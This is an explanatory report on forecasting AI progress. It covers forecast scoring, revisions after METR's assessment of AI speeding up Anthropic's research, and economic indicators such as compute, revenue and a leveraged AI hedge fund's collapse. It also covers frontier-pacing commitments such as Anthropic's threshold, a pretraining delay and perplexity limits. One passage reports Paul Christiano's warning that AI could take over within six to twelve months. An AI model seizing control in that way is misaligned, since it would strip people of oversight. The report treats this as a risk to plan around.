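The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. With the same numbers as before:

| Forecast | Score if the speed-up is real | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 4% | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| Model B, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
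| Both, weighted four to one, 11.2% | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. If the true chance is 40%, a forecaster who answers 40% will score 0.24 on average, while one who answers 4% will average a worse 0.37.

Benjamin Todd, for instance, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. It did so in September 2026, so his forecast scores 0.86. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast scores a much better 0.16, but it would have scored the same if the solution had come in 2039. With only one distant deadline, the score can't show whether a forecaster expected progress to be far too slow. Also asking for the probability by 2027, 2030 and 2035 would have shown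 this.

Forecasts also have to be scored over many questions. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. But three related questions about one company are far too few to conclude that answering 50% would generally be as good.

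Even a season of questions may not show which of two good forecasters is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question on that tournament's own scale. If the teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

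Forecasts also need to be collected before anyone knows the answers. Several papers have found that AI models beat superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, but those papers tested the models on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats these results skeptically because information about the outcomes can leak into the test. Knowing the outcome can also influence people who try to reconstruct what they would have predicted.

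### Who changed their minds

Greenblatt has revised his own forecasts in both directions. He had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but they didn't. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explained that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year. This was faster than the 185 days in 2024 but too slow for his most aggressive scenario, so he moved his forecast later.

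In early 2026 he moved back towards earlier dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 as a little under 30%, up from about 15%. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now put the ratio at about 20. In his own tests, agents had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two huge software projects, though they still showed poor judgement on research. He also called his numbers unstable, because he had shifted towards later dates in the previous week just by thinking more.

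Subtracting one of Greenblatt's median dates from another can overstate how long he expects between milestones. His median for AI matching the value of human researchers is about three and a half years before his median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. But if the first milestone comes before 2035, he expects the second only about 1.75 years later. The gap between the medians is larger because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and those possible delays add up and push the later median out.

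After METR's November assessment, Cotra calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, which she called the naive extrapolation. Paul Christiano warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel moved to expecting superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said that without a slowdown he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

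Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Ege Erdil, for example, has a median of 2040 for full automation. Someone could read METR's assessment carefully and still not change their forecast. If they think test scores rose because Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning, they would expect the same rise whether or not AI was speeding up research. By Bayes' theorem, if both explanations make the evidence about equally likely, the odds between them should stay about the same. Mowshowitz had little need to change his forecast either, because he already believed what the companies had been saying.

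### Earlier automation or a runaway

Much of this discussion conflated the question of when AI will be able to do all AI research with the question of whether an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating by itself until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's assessment strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for an explosion.

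Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, asks whether AI's improvement of itself could keep accelerating even if the amount of compute stayed fixed. Suppose each gain in capability led to another gain 0.8 times as large. The gains would shrink, and together they would come to five times the first one. If each were 1.1 times as large as the last, they would keep growing. Davidson breaks the loop into three stages:

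- **More capable models provide more research labour.** He now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because labour seems to have grown very fast while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
- **More labour increases the total research effort.** This evidence moved him only slightly. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour clearly isn't useless, but a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
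- **More research effort produces more capable models.** He thinks this link is a bit stronger than he did, because some of the faster progress in late 2025 probably came from improvements being easier to find.

Some of this holds even if AI didn't cause the speed-up. If AI didn't provide much extra labour, then ordinary research must have become more productive, which strengthens the third link. That doesn't follow if hiring or research compute also grew unusually fast, which outsiders can't rule out at Anthropic.

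Davidson concludes that an explosion might or might not happen, and is less confident in one than the AI Futures Project seems to be. The fifth method in the project's November table uses his model, but that model predicts superintelligence in about a year only if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Anyone who thinks there is a 50% chance that they can should give the resulting date correspondingly less weight. Even without an explosion, automating research would make progress much faster, so a government could face the first problem even if the second never came.

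### The track record so far

Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of their short-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress.

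The institute's current panel, LEAP, surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and strong forecasters every month. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked some of its forecasts, including his own as a member:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April |
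| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd blames his own early misses partly on forecasting a pace midway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and mainly underestimated capabilities and revenue.

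The panel's experts and superforecasters both expected more impact from AI when surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey came before METR's assessment, so it can't show how the panel reacted to that assessment.

The 421 people in the 2025 survey did better on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the result was 81%. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, they expected 62%, and the result was 82%. But they forecast $16 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the total was $30.4 billion. They followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

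Those who held that view did about as well as those who expected it later. So a good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open how short-term accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years. The institute hopes to find out as questions about 2030 resolve.

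*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough for its authors to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months and happen in late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%.

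The 65% was an average over groups of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Coding horizons were on pace with the model behind the scenario, but grew at only two-thirds of the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than forecast.

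A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the average hid the most important result. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and much of the 65% came from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the graders replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario, which is harder to dismiss as a benchmark effect. Todd also found that revenue was ahead. Anthropic's was about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

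The measure that had been furthest behind then changed the most. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 times was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that reversal reflects real progress since February, and part comes from replacing the group's rough estimate with one based on METR's access to Anthropic. If METR's figure is too high, the grade for *AI 2027* will have to come down again.

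## Reading compute, spending and revenue, and what investors have done

Many of the latest forecasts depend on METR's assessment of a single company. Spending, borrowing and revenue offer some evidence from outside that company, because permit offices, lenders and customers keep their own records. Spending and borrowing come before revenue, since a company has to raise money, order chips and build a data centre before it can train a much larger model and then sell it. Customers then need time to find uses for the model.

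| Indicator | Rough timing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing and chip orders | Often a year or more before the models they make possible | Buyers can cancel orders, or use the chips to serve customers |
| Data centres under construction | Months to years before | The building looks the same whatever the computers do |
| Rental price of chips | About the same time as new capabilities | A shortage of chips also raises the price |
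| Revenue | Months after | Growth can rise because one company gains market share |
| Business adoption | Months to years after | Paying for a tool isn't the same as relying on it |
| Productivity | Years after | Many other things affect it |

### Estimating compute from the air

Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate each large data centre's power use, computing capacity and construction timeline. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building can be used to estimate the power used inside it. If the equipment can remove 500 megawatts of heat, and each chip, with its share of the servers and networking, draws 1.25 kilowatts, the site can cool about 400,000 chips. Permits for generators and grid connections help check the power estimate, and repeated images show whether construction is on schedule.

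Estimating compute from power is less certain. If the owner installs chips that do twice as much work per watt, the site's computing capacity doubles without any visible change. Satellite coverage is also uneven, and in January 2026 Epoch AI was still looking for money to extend its tracking to China and other countries.

Epoch AI estimates from separate data on chip sales that the world's total AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to early 2026, slower than the fourfold annual growth in compute for the largest training runs. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's chips would double in about three and a half years. Companies can keep this up for a while, but not indefinitely. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined compute, power and data, and judged that the likely bottlenecks to continuing the trend until 2030 were surmountable.

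Spending is a poor substitute for compute because the price of compute changes. Todd estimates that the price has historically fallen by around 30% a year. At that rate, a company that quadruples its spending in a year gets 5.7 times as much compute. But in the four months before Todd's article, in early 2026, the price rose by 30%. If it rose by that much over a year, the same company would get only about 3.1 times as much.

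The price of renting AI chips may be a useful indicator. Todd argues that if AI could do the work of a human professional, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run it. An H100, a common Nvidia chip, rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. A typical American white-collar worker costs around $50 an hour, so the rental price could rise a long way before the chip stopped being cheaper than human workers. If the price rose for years while chip production also grew, that would be a strong sign that AI was becoming more valuable, but a rise of a few months could just mean that chipmakers had underestimated demand.

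### Faster growth without a faster company

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. But an industry's revenue growth can speed up even if no single company's does. Todd's three growth figures for the frontier companies rise from 3.2 to 4.7 to 8 times. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

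Two imaginary companies show how this works. Company A grows 2.5-fold every year and Company B tenfold, and neither ever changes pace:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 225 | 563 | 1,406 |
| Company B | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100 | 325 | 1,563 | 11,406 |
| Growth of the total | | 3.3 times | 4.8 times | 7.3 times |
| B's share of the total | 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |

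The total's growth rate is the average of the two companies' rates, weighted by their revenue at the start of the year, so it climbs towards ten but can never pass it. A rise from three to seven could happen without either company speeding up, but growth of more than tenfold would prove that at least one had.

The example comes close to Todd's three figures, though the real companies grew less steadily. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, a pace that would multiply it by 81 in a year, so some of the increase that spring did come from a company speeding up. Todd doubted that this pace could last, because there wasn't enough compute to serve so many customers. It was unclear whether Anthropic would slow to OpenAI's rate once it had caught up.

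By September it hadn't. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from at most about $10 billion at the end of 2025 to about $65 billion in September 2026, or roughly twelvefold growth a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was still growing nearly eightfold a year up to July. Anthropic's own growth is more informative because a change in market shares can't produce it.

Adoption figures depend heavily on which businesses they cover. *As AI bubble warnings mount* (Goldman, 2025) cites data from the payments company Ramp, in which 44% of US businesses paid for AI tools, up from 5% in 2023. More than a year later, the Census Bureau's survey found that only a quarter used AI (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). Ramp's customers probably adopt new software sooner than most firms, so the change within either source is a better guide to adoption than a comparison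 of the two.

Productivity responds last, partly because people use AI for only a small share of their work, about 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025. If AI had halved the time those tasks took, total working time would have fallen by less than 3%. Spread over several years, a gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Weak productivity growth is therefore good evidence that models haven't yet transformed most jobs, but not that they have stopped improving.

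### A hedge fund built on a forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known attempt to profit from a capability forecast. In 2024, after publishing "Situational Awareness", he started a hedge fund of the same name, though he had no investment experience. His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. One investor told Goldman that Aschenbrenner thought AGI would affect the economy so much that the only way to take full advantage of it was to trade in the world's most liquid markets.

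Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund bought shares in companies that supply AI developers and shorted (bet against) industries that AI might hurt. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes a portfolio of about 30 US holdings worth roughly $5.5 billion. The largest was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund also held shares in Bitcoin miners, whose sites already had the electricity that AI data centres needed. The portfolio followed directly from the forecast that power and computing capacity would become scarce.

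The strategy did extremely well for two years. The fund, which had eight employees, reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026, and its assets peaked at $45 billion. The Decoder notes that Aschenbrenner asked investors for new capital only days before the collapse.

Much of that return came from borrowed money. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall by about 17%, they are worth $333 and the investor has $33 of capital left, so the debt is now nine times the capital instead of three. To get back to three, the investor has to sell about $200 of shares, or 60% of what is left, and repay debt with the money. If the holdings are large, those sales push the price down further.

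Something like this happened in July, when traders became anxious about spending on AI infrastructure without clear returns, and some memory-chip shares fell by 30%. The fund lost money both on the shares it held and on the software companies it had shorted, which went up, as 龙 reported in *本轮牛市“最大神话”落幕！* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Rivals worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. Its banks then demanded more collateral. They had been eager to lend, with some offering four to five times the fund's capital, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI*. Barclays had refused to work with the fund because of its exposure to one sector.

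On 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought most of the public portfolio of Aschenbrenner's fund, at more than 10% below its market value. Aschenbrenner's fund survived with about $10 billion, including its stake in Anthropic, and he told investors that he took full responsibility. The fund was down 67% for the month but still up about 80% for the year. Those figures are consistent with the first-half return, since 5.39 times 0.33 is 1.78. Someone who had invested on 1 July needed their remaining money to roughly triple to break even.

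International Business Times' *Citadel Bought Assets From Collapsed Situational Awareness At a Discount* (2026) reports that Citadel's main fund gained 5.9% in July. However much of that gain came from the Situational Awareness purchase, an investor doesn't need any view about AGI to buy shares cheaply from someone who has to sell.

The fund resumed trading in September and ended the month up 88.5% for the year after fees, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. By then it held call options, which pay off if a share rises above a set price, and had bought AI shares again, including more than $440 million of the Australian cloud company SharonAI. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. If the fund kept its whole stake, it lost about $255 million on SharonAI that month. But the filing lists its holdings on a single day, 30 September,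 so it may have sold before the fall, as Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes.

### A good forecast and a bad bet

Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, drew the lesson for The Free Press that "you never go full Kelly". The Kelly formula gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, if the bettor's probabilities are right. For a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, that is 20% of the bettor's wealth each time. If the true chance is 55%, the right stake is 10%, and the wealth of a bettor who keeps staking 20% will not grow in the long run, despite winning more than half the bets. Many investors stake half the Kelly amount or less for this reason, and a forecast as uncertain as the date of AGI calls for even more caution.

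Neither the fund's gains nor its later losses therefore show whether Aschenbrenner was right about AI. Chip and power companies could have prospered because AGI was close, or because many companies wanted useful but limited AI. Suppose that AI infrastructure shares had an 80% chance of doubling if AGI was coming soon, and a 60% chance if it wasn't. Someone who put the chance of AGI soon at 25% should raise it to only 31% after the shares doubled, because they were likely to double even if AGI wasn't coming soon.

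News stories about market moves have the same weakness. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, costing it almost $600 billion in market value, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model. Investors had learned that capable AI could be built with less computing power, and they feared Nvidia would sell fewer chips. In February 2026 commentators blamed a fall in software and payments shares on a fictional scenario from Citrini Research, in which AI causes mass unemployment by 2028. The scenario contained no new measurements, so the fall was at most evidence of investors' worries.

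During the July selloff, the fund manager Vuk Vukovic thought Wednesday's fall was "completely unwarranted" and that something else must be behind it. The next day he learned about Aschenbrenner's forced sales. Wednesday's prices partly reflected one fund's debts, so they could have misled anyone using them to judge AI progress.

### Whether interest rates would rise first

Individual shares respond to too many things to make a good test of AGI forecasts. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a broader one in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Their argument is that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, and would rather borrow. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. Either belief, if enough people held it, should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a simplified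 form:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and δ is zero. With growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If investors expected seven years at 2% followed by three years at 20%, growth would average 7.4%, and the ten-year real rate should be about 8.4%.

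US ten-year real rates were around 2% in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that bond investors gave little weight to such a scenario. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also used data from many countries to show that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, which the argument depends on.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, that means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. This counts against the view that each release brought investors closer to expecting AGI. But there were few releases, other news moved bonds in the same weeks, and investors may have expected a given AI model to be better than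 it was.

The main objection to the interest-rate test is that its formula treats everyone as one typical saver who will get richer. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push rates down even if they expected AGI next year. Rates can also rise without any belief in AGI, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, and government deficits have a similar effect. So we would need to know why real rates had risen before treating the rise as a forecast, and low rates are stronger evidence about what investors believe than about what AI will do.

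Investors might be wrong for a long time, because betting against them is hard. Someone who expects AGI can bet on higher interest rates by shorting long-term bonds, but may have to wait years while lenders ask for collateral, as Aschenbrenner's lenders did. A bet on human extinction pays out only for those who sell it beforehand to people who come to expect extinction later.

### People who know too much to trade

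Information reaches prices when people trade on it, and many of the people who know most about frontier models aren't allowed to trade on what they know. US securities law generally forbids trading on important information that isn't public if the trade breaches a duty of trust or confidence. The prohibition can extend to shares in other companies. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, a jury in 2024 found a drug company employee liable for buying options in a similar company after learning that his employer was about to be sold.

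For an Anthropic employee who knew in March 2026 how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking, shorting a cybersecurity company before the April announcement could have been illegal, even though Anthropic wasn't publicly traded. An outside evaluator who had promised confidentiality could have faced the same problem. These restrictions exist for good reasons, but because of them, prices probably reflect insiders' knowledge least in the weeks when it differs most from everyone else's.

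Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so its employees now hold unpublished information about a listed company. They can still sell, for example under a schedule they arranged when they had no such information. They also have an ordinary financial reason to sell, because an employee could lose their job and most of their savings in the same month if AI shares crash.

Financial interests can also bias public forecasts in either direction, since a short seller gains if readers stop believing that AGI is near. Aschenbrenner had personal ties to the industry as well as his fund. In August, he married the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive while his fund held a large stake in the company. Roytburg doesn't allege that confidential information changed hands. According to Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026), the Securities and Exchange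 Commission, the US markets regulator, has sent subpoenas to banks about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't imply wrongdoing and may end without action.

Groups that measure AI progress also have investors as customers. Epoch AI's paid consulting clients in 2025 included the venture firm Sequoia Capital and the hedge fund Bridgewater. Epoch AI discloses such interests, and individual forecasters could do the same by stating whether they own AI shares and roughly how much of their wealth is in them.

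### Debts that fall due before the revenue

Central banks see a danger that AI companies and their lenders may have prepared for more demand than will arrive in time. The International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England both warned in October 2025 that share prices could fall sharply if enthusiasm for AI faded. By November 2026 the Bank had turned its attention to debt, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in a customer that uses the money to buy its chips. Trouble at one company can then spread quickly to the others.

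This can happen even to a company that is right about what AI will eventually do. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for chips that it expects to rent out for $5 billion a year. If rental prices fall by the usual 30% a year and its customers arrive two years late, the chips will bring in only about $2.5 billion in their first year of use, which may not be enough to pay its lenders.

A wave of such defaults would also delay new models, because lenders would demand higher rates or stop lending, and companies would cancel the data centres meant to train those models. New borrowing is therefore an early sign of more compute, but when it grows much faster than revenue, it is also an early sign that the growth in compute could stop.

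## Deciding in advance what a measurement should change

Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund had to decide what to sell while prices were falling and its banks were demanding collateral. An AI company can face similar pressure when it measures something alarming. It may have a half-trained model, customers waiting for it and a rival a few months behind, all of which give the company a motive to find fault with the measurement. The same people would have judged the measurement more fairly a year earlier, because less depended on the answer then.

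Committing to a response in advance also lets outsiders check whether a company follows through. If a company promises in January to delay training once progress has doubled in speed, anyone can see in November whether it kept its promise. If it waits until November to choose a response, nobody can tell whether the measurement affected its decision.

The drawback of deciding in advance is that the rule may rely on a measurement that stops working, as METR's old tasks did within months of Ajeya Cotra's forecast about them. A company should therefore be free to revise a threshold, but it should do so before the next result comes in and explain why.

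A usable threshold needs a defined quantity, a baseline to compare it with, someone to judge the comparison, and an action that follows. "We will slow down if AI starts to transform our research" includes an action but lacks the other three, so two honest people could disagree about whether the condition had been met.

### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

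- It observes or expects overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

This is much more precise than most corporate promises, but it still leaves a lot to judgement. METR's estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, so the choice of baseline could determine whether Anthropic has met the threshold. The word "plausibly" also makes the causal requirement easy to meet, because someone who suspects that reinforcement learning explains the speed-up could still agree that AI plausibly does.

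The burden of proof matters as much. The 95% interval around METR's 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If later intervals are proportionally as wide, a company that waits until the whole interval is above 2 won't act until its estimate reaches about 2.5. A company that acts unless the whole interval is below 2 will act at about 1.4. Anthropic's wording is closer to the second, more cautious rule, because it covers expected progress as well as observed progress. How much earlier Anthropic would act as a result depends on how far ahead it looks.

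Between August and November, Anthropic and its evaluators gave several different accounts of whether it had met the threshold:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | AI had sped up research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Early November | Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
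| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it with the models it had on 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra, in a personal capacity | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in an amended filing | It had met the threshold |

In August, Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two and its models were still improving, so it had good reason to ask whether it expected to pass two soon. The answer "not yet" covers only what it had already observed.

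METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should come well before the danger. A company would strongly resist acknowledging that it had crossed the threshold if that meant admitting a model was dangerous. It can more easily be honest about a threshold that triggers fairly light precautions, since a false alarm would do little harm.

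Anthropic based its statement of 10 November on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its models can't have changed much in the few days since the original filing, so it probably changed its reading of the evidence, or of its own rule, after METR published its assessment.

The type of document may matter too. US investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a registration filing, or over the omission of an important risk, but they can't easily sue over a warning that turns out to be unnecessary. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to disclose risks generously in a filing, whereas people writing a safety report may prefer to sound reassuring. This is a reason to trust the August wording less, but it also means the November wording isn't purely a scientific judgement.

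This legal liability partly addresses a complaint from political communication scholar David Karpf. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared METR's monitoring of the company to bank regulation. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it can't make the company act. Investors can seek damages for a misleading filing, but they have no obvious way to enforce a safety precaution.

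### Six weeks, or two to three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do a great deal of good. He proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has already taken on its own.

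The best-known step is a delay that Amodei described in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had recently decided to require better security and alignment first. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project measured the delay differently. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, compared it with two versions of a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The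 figures are medians from the group's forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

By the same model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The likely reason is that research continues in the meantime, so when pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use every improvement it has found since November. A waiting period, by contrast, interferes with the research itself with each new model, which is probably why a 14-day wait can add up to four weeks.

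Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead over its rivals and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and to improve its alignment. If Anthropic's security is much better in January, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous AI.

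But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that happened, because they know the length of the delay but not what level of security would end it. If Anthropic had named a test that its defences must pass before pretraining could start, an evaluator could check the result. The phrase "at least six weeks" allows for such a test but doesn't commit the company to one.

The waiting period is closer to a usable threshold because it has a fixed length and applies to every new frontier model. Its weak point is the definition of a new model. Lifland's estimate for the 60–90-day wait makes the generous assumption that the rule covers every incremental improvement. If a company could call an improved model an update and use it immediately, the delay would be shorter.

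Lifland wants to go much further. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years. It also prefers limits on research compute to rules that block a model until its developer shows that it is safe, since nobody yet has a reliable way to do so. The project's comparison of the three measures is useful even to readers who don't share its forecasts or accept that programme. Without it, a government choosing between a long training delay and a short wait before internal use might well assume that the longer one does more.

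### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of commitment. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggests that companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. The article includes the measurements of OpenAI's own models that showed a sharp change in February 2026.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

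loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it had chosen each token from four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a level that perplexity may not fall below.

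Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One clear advantage over a six-week delay is that the wait ends when the company reaches the milestone, not on a set date. Perplexity may also be a better basis for a limit than training compute. A METR employee, speaking personally, pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a cap on training compute alone would miss.

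Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

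OpenAI's data support the first of these objections. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A limit set in 2023 a little below GPT-4's perplexity would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model, and allowed the reasoning models that doubled the pace of progress.

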